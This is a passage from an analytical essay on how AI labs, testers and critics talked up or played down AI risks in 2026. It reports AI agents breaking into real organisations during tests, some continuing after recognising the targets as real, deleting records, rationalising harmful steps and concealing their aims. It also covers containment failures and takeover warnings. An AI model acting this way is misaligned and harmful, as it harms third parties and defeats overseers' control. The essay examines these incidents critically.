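The attack also led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and delay the release of its next model, Astra (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). On 7 August, well before California sued, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) already put the cost to the company in the millions. The model that did most of the hacking was not for sale, and OpenAI blocked even its own researchers from using it.

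The suspicion is more plausible when applied to how OpenAI described the event. Phrases such as "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and the invitation to defenders to try its models could appear in marketing material. But a company can make use of a disaster it would much rather have avoided. The losses are good evidence that OpenAI did not stage the incident, but weak evidence that it described it accurately.

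### A warning shot

In August, OpenAI preferred to call the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The security vendor Rapid7 had used the same comparison a month earlier in *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026). The phrase implies that the harm was limited and that the incident points to a greater danger.

The harm seems to have been limited. Xinhua reported that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. According to The Next Web, the agents issued their destructive commands only in a trial mode that shows what a command would do without carrying it out.

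There is also good evidence for part of the greater danger. The AI Security Institute's simulated network had no defenders, but Hugging Face is a real company with working, if imperfect, monitoring, and the agents still gained administrator-level control of some of its systems. This single case shows that such attacks are possible, though it can't establish how often they would succeed.

It is much less clear whether agents like these would cause serious damage if a task seemed to call for it, which was one of the questions METR's agreement ruled out. The incident is also weak evidence about the products people use. OpenAI said its production safeguards would have detected the behaviour, and METR thought the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this. The phrase "for the world" draws attention away from where the warning mainly applies,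 which is inside labs, where companies run their strongest models with the fewest restrictions and outsiders see the least.

Others took the attack as support for concerns they already had. The Next Web described three reactions in the weeks that followed. More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked Washington to help slow automated AI development if it outran human control. Germany's digital minister said it was "five minutes to midnight" for European self-sufficiency in AI. More than 125 British lawmakers backed a campaign to have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, recognised as a threat to national and global security. In securitization terms, each move had a different referent object: human control, European independence and the security of states. The break-in is reasonable evidence for the employees' worry, since a leading lab did lose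 control of its agents. It supports the German minister's position much less, because a European lab that ran the same test in the same way could have lost control just as easily.

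## Test breakouts at Anthropic and Meta, and an intrusion at Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests for similar cases. On 30 July 2026 it reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Meta confirmed a comparable incident six days later. In October, the start-up Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business systems.

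Incidents like these can make a company look powerful, careless or both. About half the time in these cases, companies responded as one would then expect, exaggerating dangers that showed off their products and playing down those that exposed their own negligence. Readers therefore can't rely on that expectation to correct for a company's slant without seeing the evidence.

### Anthropic's account in July

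Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude got into real systems during exercises in which it had to find hidden text on another machine. The exercises ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude could reach the internet.

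In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped after concluding that the organisation was real.

Anthropic described this in modest terms, writing that Claude had used basic techniques and had reached the internet by "an open path". The press was less restrained. Zimmermann (2026) carried the headline *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*, although the environment was not isolated and Anthropic had said that no model deliberately tried to escape.

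Anthropic also admitted carelessness, saying that it and Irregular could have checked the connections before the tests, monitored the logs during them and reviewed the records more thoroughly. The prediction was therefore wrong on both counts.

Anthropic did play down the models' behaviour. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models' conduct. Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything it found was simulated. A company known for its safety work risks less by admitting to a badly configured test than to a model that knowingly does harm.

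The same post contained evidence against this reading. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

### What Anthropic took back

In a later, much longer assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but went ahead at about the same rate until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies given the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise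 real systems. Anthropic now blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

Later findings undercut other reassuring parts of the July account. Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as one reason for "cautious optimism", but when researchers restarted that model, it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. The new assessment said that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned, and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

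Under the reversed version of Kaufmann's tests, the July post deflated the threat because Anthropic accepted thin evidence of safety. Haste is a plausible explanation, since Anthropic published the post within a week of finding the incidents. The correction is more credible because it hurt Anthropic's reputation.

Anthropic corrected its account when METR was about to investigate, and it found the fourth incident while assembling records for METR. Their agreement lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR, which is broader access than OpenAI had allowed. A company that expects such an investigation has good reason to correct its own account first. Anthropic also cited the difficulty of testing models as a reason to slow the development of frontier AI, a policy it supports, so the more alarming account was not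 entirely against its interests.

The new account still included some reassurances, some better supported than others. Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic still called the lower rate concerning.

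### Meta's statement and the charge of advertising

Meta's case seems to have become public through a leak. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had changed another company's internal systems. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quoted a Meta spokesperson who confirmed the incident and attributed it to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like the models in the incidents at other companies, and promised a full retrospective.

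This fits the part of the prediction about negligence. Meta named its supplier as the cause and reminded reporters that its rivals had the same problem, but did not explain in the quoted remarks why its own staff had not noticed the open connection. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta in a letter about its own containment, its detection of unusual activity and its rules for testing models with weaker safeguards.

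In *Meta pinned its model breakout on Irregular*, Scott saw the disclosure as promotion. Meta announced Muse Spark 1.2 just as the news was spreading, and Scott argued that a story about a dangerous model made Meta look like one of the leaders it had been chasing.

If this were a strategy, Meta would have chosen the timing or emphasised the model's power, and there is little sign of either. If the news came from a leak, Meta did not pick the date. Its statement did not name the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), and blaming an open connection made the hack sound easier. Companies usually plan product launches in advance, so the two announcements could have coincided just as easily if the leak had been unwelcome. Scott cited no Meta marketing that used the incident. The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic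 may have flattered Meta a little, but it excused the company at least as much.

### How much of the blame belongs to Irregular

Irregular was also involved in an OpenAI incident. ComplexDiscovery describes that incident as a separate one in a third-party test, so it should not be confused with the attack on Hugging Face. The word "breakout" makes such incidents easy to confuse. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier to reach Hugging Face, while the Claude models and Muse Spark went through a gap that people had left open. In tests that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August, Mythos 5 and other models had permission to use the internet and took 19 actions there that the institute had not authorized. A better barrier would not have helped in that case, because no model escaped.

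Irregular first replied that the incidents did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were no "current open issues", as quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The second phrase covers only its systems in August, not how long the connection had been open. Later that month, Irregular published a review of what had gone wrong. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, it acknowledged that it had "unintentionally" given the models internet access, but argued that testers need such access to measure a model's full hacking ability. Even if so, that doesn't excuse accidentally opening a connection in a test whose instructions said there was none.

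Irregular blamed a wrong setting. This explanation was duller and more embarrassing than the predicted one, which was that an extraordinary model had defeated a sound environment. One possible reason is that a wrong setting is easy to fix, while no lab would want to buy a test environment that models can break out of. Irregular also depends on the labs for business, so it had little to gain from pointing out their mistakes.

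The record supports giving Irregular most of the blame for the open connection. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that Irregular had built, and Meta named the same firm. But Anthropic used the word "misunderstanding" as well as "misconfiguration", which suggests that it may share some of the blame. It has not explained who was supposed to make sure the connection was closed.

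The labs are responsible for much of what followed. They ran the tests without their usual safeguards. Anthropic's instructions did not tell Claude which systems were off limits, and the runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work without anyone stepping in. The first incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside testers who run unreleased models without safeguards, which suggests that its earlier checks on those testers were too weak. Meta has disclosed too little for anyone to judge its share of the responsibility.

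### What Cathedral and Anthropic each had to sell

Cathedral's founders came from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body once led by Elon Musk. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the start-up had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. 凤凰网 reported that three federal agencies had recently hired it for security work. Getting into a leading AI lab is an excellent demonstration for a company that sells AI security to governments. Commerce may not have been the only motive, because one founder, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic.

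Anthropic had invited this kind of test through a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. It had not sought the publicity, though, and it needs customers to trust it with their data.

Cathedral said in a draft report, which The Washington Post saw, that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. They got in through third-party business software. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact details and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached Anthropic's source code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or users' conversations with Claude.

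These accounts hardly conflict, because Cathedral listed the most embarrassing things it had seen and Anthropic listed the most valuable things Cathedral had not seen. Most of the remaining claims could be checked, but mainly against records that the two companies hold.

| Statement | Made by | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral | Times recorded in either company's logs |
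| Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software | Anthropic | The same logs |
| Cathedral did not reach conversations, code or weights | Anthropic | Anthropic's logs |
| Cathedral did not report everything it had done | Anthropic | A comparison of Cathedral's report with the logs |
| Cathedral looked at as little data as possible | Cathedral | The logs and whatever data it kept |
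| The findings matter for national security | Cathedral | No single record; it depends on what the messages contained and how a hostile state could use them |

The first two statements can both be true, because the companies measured time from different starting points. The days of failed attempts are good evidence that Anthropic's own software was harder to attack, but an intruder needs only one way in.

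Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company's systems had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it" and that it had cut off access "the same day". The quoted remarks don't make clear which day that was. If it was the day of the first alert, the defence worked fairly well, but if it was the day Cathedral reported the intrusion, Anthropic may have had a warning and not acted on it in time.

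Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, which did not address the accusation. The flaws were just as serious even if Cathedral did break the rules.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of Cognition, an AI coding company, read the report at the newspaper's request and considered the problem significant. He said that connecting outside software to company systems is a risk for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed it better. His comments support Cathedral's account of the flaws, but not its wider claims.

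A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, went further and said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That is a fair worry about ordinary business systems, but it is not evidence that anyone could have stolen Claude itself. The official also served in an administration that was employing Cathedral and had been fighting with Anthropic. Still, "limited" may understate the loss, because the messages included discussions of advanced AI models that a rival could find useful.

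This case fits the prediction well. Cathedral stressed the speed of its product. In its espionage report a year earlier, Anthropic had presented AI agents using ordinary tools as a major change in the threat. When agents used ordinary software flaws against Anthropic, the company stressed how little they had reached. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, as Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) reported. Some of the difference in tone was justified, because spies carried out the first campaign and researchers who reported their findings carried out the second.

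### Disclosures that nobody forced

Anthropic's decision to publish in July fits the prediction least well. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing, so it might have been able to keep the incidents quiet. Instead, it published the most damaging passages of the models' reasoning and later released a full transcript of the Mythos 5 run.

But staying silent was also risky, because Anthropic had to tell the victims and Irregular, and any of them could have talked to the press. OpenAI had also just admitted to something worse, which made it a good time to disclose. Anthropic's post ended with a list of differences between the two cases, all in Anthropic's favour. These advantages help explain the timing, but not why Anthropic included so much detail that counted against its own conclusion.

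One could save the prediction by adding that companies admit to whichever failing is least damaging to them. That fits Anthropic's preference for admitting to an "operational failure" and Irregular's for admitting to a wrong setting. But nobody outside a company knows which admission it considers least damaging, and anyone who infers this from the company's own statement can make the theory fit any statement.

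The chance that someone else would check the facts may better predict candour. Anthropic was most open about its models when METR was about to read the records. It was least precise about Cathedral, where it held most of the logs that would settle the argument.

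## Extinction warnings around Anthropic's stock-market filing

Over the summer of 2026, the labs and their critics argued about past events. By mid-September, much of the argument was about whether AI would cause human extinction. Unlike the earlier disputes, this one couldn't be settled by checking the right logs. The change began with a resignation at Anthropic, seven weeks before the company filed to go public.

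### From test incidents to human extinction

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. In posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The article linked the posts to the summer's incidents and said both companies' models had "broken out" of their tests, although Claude had gone through a connection that people had left open.

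Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, agreed with Coxon the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. He also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about later systems that could improve themselves. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), most headlines left this out, much as the GPT-2 headlines had left out OpenAI's doubts.

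The incidents support part of the warning. Labs had lost control of agents, the agents had organised themselves, and staff had missed the signs. Extinction would require much more, including models far more capable than today's that pursued harmful aims and that nobody could stop. Hubinger acknowledged that gap in a caveat. Coxon mostly ignored it in posts predicting systems that could soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" and acquire real power. How capable systems become and how much power they acquire are separate questions, and Kaufmann lists giving the most extreme answer to each as a sign of threat inflation. A columnist at Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no "receipts".

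Two of the autumn's warnings included timeframes. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the internet. If 2027 passed without such events, both warnings would be weaker but not disproved, because both are hedged.

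Some people overstated Hubinger's and Coxon's beliefs when retelling them. Senator Bernie Sanders, who promised a bill to pause AI development, said that the people building the technology "admit" it could threaten humanity's future. "Admit" implies an established fact, but Hubinger had offered a personal estimate. The computer scientist Cal Newport went further by titling a blog post *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Estimating a risk is different from making a threat, though it is fair to ask why a company would keep creating a risk that its own staff consider so high.

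### Why a prospectus is weak evidence

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains the prospectus for investors. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the prospectus's central sentence on extinction, which says "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

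Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the risk factors in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of stock-market launches. The risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, while SpaceX's filing had 38 out of more than 250.

The length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger, however. The next longest in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology hardly anyone considers an extinction risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

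Companies have a legal incentive to list risks in these filings. Investors who lose money can sue a company, its directors and its banks if the filing left out an important fact. Courts are also more likely to dismiss a complaint about an optimistic forecast if a specific warning appeared beside it. Such warnings matter more in a company's first sale of shares, because a 1995 law that protects many corporate forecasts does not cover it. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted the filing to list extinction as a risk, however likely its executives thought it was.

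Anthropic's statements about its own record are more informative, because courts have let investors sue companies for describing something as a mere possibility after it had happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These statements could help a future plaintiff, so they are harder to explain as padding.

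By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and considers the danger severe, objects in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The wording supports this. Anthropic wrote "we believe" when it predicted that AI would change the economy more than electricity or the internet had, but "concerns have been raised" when it came to extinction. Hubinger had written "we" about the same danger seven weeks earlier, and Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anthropic applied a double standard by presenting the benefits as its own belief and the worst danger as other people's worry, and the effect is threat deflation. It was more direct about weapons, stating that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people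 develop chemical or biological ones.

The account of the test incidents was also fairly reassuring. Mills reports that Anthropic had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. This is compatible with the "recklessness" Anthropic had described earlier, since the models were reckless in carrying out an assigned task, but an investor would learn less from it than from the earlier description.

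Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was racing towards self-improving systems was, however, close to what the company told investors in the filing. Mowshowitz reads the filing's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

### Three claims in one accusation

Many critics dismissed the warnings as criti-hype, a term that the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Vinsel was mainly criticising academics, journalists and other outsiders who believed companies' boasts and turned them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps trying to sell investors a "mind-control ray". Critics who warn that Meta can control minds support Zuckerberg's pitch to investors.

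The argument in its original form is that the technology is less powerful than the critics suppose and that their warnings help the company. It does not include the claim that the critics want to help. Vinsel later discussed AI doom on a VICE podcast, which introduced such predictions as what people tell you "when they're selling something". When the people giving the warnings work for the companies, the argument usually also includes a claim about their motive.

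The writers who used it in autumn 2026 did not all make the same claims. The Canadian critic Paris Marx made all three in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). Marx argued that stories of escaping agents "generate press and impress potential investors", compared the danger to science fiction, and considered the companies' damage to the environment the greater threat. Richard Seymour argued similarly in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026).

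Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, made a narrower claim in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepted that the risks could be real and that Coxon might be sincere, but argued that the warnings were part of the sale, "intentional or not", joking that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with your emails.

The three claims need different evidence, because a company could warn for profit and still be right about the danger, or warn sincerely and gain nothing.

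### Motive

The belief is much older than the companies. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that researchers have been writing about extinction from AI since the mid-2000s. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Several of the best-known people who hold the belief also have no AI product to sell. Yoshua Bengio is a university scientist, and Nate Soares, whose essay Zeteo published the day before Marx's, runs a non-profit. They have other interests, such as Soares's book on the subject and his non-profit's need for donors, but neither would obviously benefit from a rise in Anthropic's share price.

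Marketing is a particularly poor explanation of what Coxon and Hubinger did. Bankers were discussing a valuation of up to $2 trillion for Anthropic, and State of AI argues that no bank would want a senior employee announcing, weeks before a share sale, that the company had no plan for its worst risk. The company's own reply was reassuring, pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow down, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

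The executives' motives are harder to judge. Warning about AI has distinguished Anthropic from its rivals for five years, and a company can give a sincere belief more prominence because it makes good publicity. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the executives' emphasis comes from belief and how much from its publicity value, and the executives may not know either.

### Effect on investors and customers

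Critics, including Seymour, often point out that the warnings have not hurt the companies' business. Serazio noted that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed a similar alarm in March 2023. But models improved greatly over the same period and revenue grew with them, which would have attracted investors anyway.

Investors seem to have largely ignored the warnings. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, said he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures. He modeled an AI disaster on CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which cut the security company's market value. His view suggests that talk of extinction does not frighten investors away, but one investor's indifference does not show that such talk attracts others.

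Serazio's own research does not fit the sales theory well. Serazio found themes of empowerment and efficiency in more than seventy television advertisements for AI, which showed it organising book clubs and writing fan letters. If danger sold software, some of these companies would presumably advertise it. Defenders of the theory could answer that the frightening message is meant for investors and the friendly one for customers. Ortutay, however, describes risk as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point to its customers, because the company courts businesses by emphasising how careful it is. That pitch depends on buyers trusting Anthropic more than its rivals, and an incident in the company's own tests undermines that trust.

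Sales figures don't settle the question. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent on the previous three months, and considers that disappointing. He blames unpopular models, rules on keeping customers' data and the time of year. The quarter included the test incidents and the first weeks of the extinction warnings, but any effect they had on sales was too small to pick out.

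### What the warnings and incidents cost

The companies also paid a price, as the table shows, though more of it came from the incidents than from talk of extinction.

| Cost in 2026 | What brought it on |
|---|---|
| The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives | Mainly the safety incidents; the investigation began in the summer, before Coxon resigned |
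| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI paused its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development | Coxon's warning, which Sanders endorsed |
| Coxon left Anthropic, and David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left OpenAI | Their view of how the companies handled safety |

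The losses from incidents are weak evidence about the warnings, because a company could lose from an incident and still profit from predicting a catastrophe. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any leading lab could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would harm its business.

The resignations are evidence against a coordinated campaign, because researchers are expensive to replace and those who leave in protest tend to criticise their employer as well as the technology. Before Coxon, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned in February, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril".

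### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics also claim that people who worry about extinction pay less attention to the harm AI already does. Lennard (2026) makes this argument about data centres and military AI in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. The computer scientist Ramón López de Mántaras, quoted in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), saw marketing, distraction and "an attempt to shirk responsibility" in the warnings.

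The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how concerned participants were about different risks.

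Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that each person has a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms.

The experiments do not rule out other versions of the argument. People read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, which is quite different from following weeks of coverage. Even if public concern can expand, politicians and editors have limited time and space, so a hearing about superintelligence might still displace one about chatbots and children. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether frightening headlines make people trust the labs more or think their products more capable, an effect that Serazio's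 argument requires.

The present harms of AI still received considerable public attention in autumn 2026, though they might have received more without the extinction warnings. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that corporate alarmism diverts attention from real harms. But they also describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the November elections, and list places from San Francisco to Thailand that had temporarily stopped building them. Five weeks after Coxon's posts, eight states sued OpenAI over harms to users.

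Luccioni and LaCroix make another argument, closer to Vinsel's original one. They think protesters who treat "AI" as a single powerful agent support the companies' account of their products, because the word covers many unrelated systems. This may well be true of a poster with a killer robot on it, but it applies less to the July incidents, in which identifiable models broke into a named company.

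### Truth

Calling a warning criti-hype assumes that it exaggerates the technology's power, so the label can't also be evidence of exaggeration. The science writer Philip Ball comes close to this mistake in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). According to the article's summary, working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". Employment biases them, but it also lets them see models and test results that nobody else can. Ball's other objection, that most of their predictions have been wrong, is better because readers can check it.

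For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. By Kaufmann's first test, a figure of 10 per cent is therefore within the range that informed people find plausible. Hubinger's claim was stronger, though, because it covered only the next ten years. The survey also had a low response rate, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.

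A wide range of expert opinion is not evidence that the danger is large. AI has caused no extinctions from which to calculate a rate, and experts in a new field can share the same mistake. State of AI calls Hubinger's figure a considered guess and notes that some serious researchers put the risk near zero.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such differences in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to break each argument into its premises, then compared the pessimistic arguments with the optimistic ones. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The speakers disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, for instance how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure, but rarely about current facts. Guests on one podcast are not a representative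 sample of experts, and people do not always give their real reasons in public.

The autumn's arguments followed the same pattern. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, told SMC Spain that there was no basis for saying humanity was "on the brink" of an existential risk, but that AI's abilities already gave reason to worry about cybersecurity. Hubinger had also called the present risk low. They disagree about systems that do not exist yet, so more detail about the summer's incidents would probably not narrow their disagreement, but evidence about how quickly AI is speeding up AI research might.

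### What the critics have to gain

Critics of the labs also benefit from attention, and some make the kinds of errors they condemn. Pull the Plug, a British campaign group, published *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) on a page that asks readers to donate and join a march. Jones listed loss of control among the dangers that insiders had predicted and wrote that "None of that has come to pass", nearly three months after OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of agents. That is threat deflation by any of the tests used so far. Later in the article, Jones called the existential threat "very real" and gave AI-built bioweapons as an example. The article's strongest complaint is that journalists repeated round numbers without asking for evidence.

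Publishers gain from the argument whoever wins it. Zeteo sold subscriptions to readers who wanted both Soares's alarm and Marx's doubts. Critics who study present harms, such as Marx and Luccioni, gain standing if the public considers those harms more important than extinction. They therefore have a reason to play down the risk of extinction, but they also have expertise on the harms they describe. Critics can also be hostile to the companies without doubting the danger. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* accepts that AI risks catastrophic harm and objects to private companies deciding how much risk to take.

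On 18 November, before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The timing ensured the most publicity. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week. An investor would want to know that the centre is a non-profit whose purpose depends on people taking AI risk seriously, and that its director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals.

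They have little bearing on the main accusation, that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause on its own if necessary. Readers can check both points against Anthropic's published policies and prospectus, and Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan supports the first. Whether this makes the company "not safe" is a matter of judgement, because "safe" has no agreed threshold. The signatories ranged from people who fear extinction to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably shared a low opinion of Anthropic's consistency rather than an estimate of the danger.

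## Claims the public could not check, October to December 2026

The argument about extinction was about AI systems that do not exist yet. In the last three months of 2026, people also argued about events that had already happened: a cyberattack on French supermarkets, a week of outages in the United States and the discovery of weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Companies, investigators and intelligence agencies held most of the facts, so everyone else had to decide whom to believe.

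### The attack on French refrigerators

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers remotely switched refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets into defrost mode, and the food inside spoiled. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, quoted the head of one chain calling the attack "unprecedented". France's finance minister told Parliament that the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to AsiaOne's *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems* (2026). A second wave in early November hit shops in around a dozen countries. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) also reports attempted attacks on British meat-processing plants and tampering with cold stores at three French blood service sites.

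On 22 October Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, wrote in a newsletter that the October attacks "may have been facilitated by agents". The only support given was a link to a Wikipedia page that did not mention agents. Marcus used this claim and other reports to argue that an earlier prediction of a "perfect storm" in cybersecurity had come true, and that regulation should cover more than the most advanced models. Politico had asked cybersecurity experts about AI's role, and they thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against "devices needlessly exposed to the internet".

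Later findings support the experts. The security firm Sekoia counted more than 2,700 Danfoss refrigeration systems that anyone could reach over the internet on the day of the attack, about 1,700 of them in France. Most ran outdated software with known flaws, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026). Hackers who can find an exposed device and look up a published flaw do not need an AI agent. Other firms that scan the internet can check Sekoia's count against their own records, which makes it better evidence than an expert's opinion.

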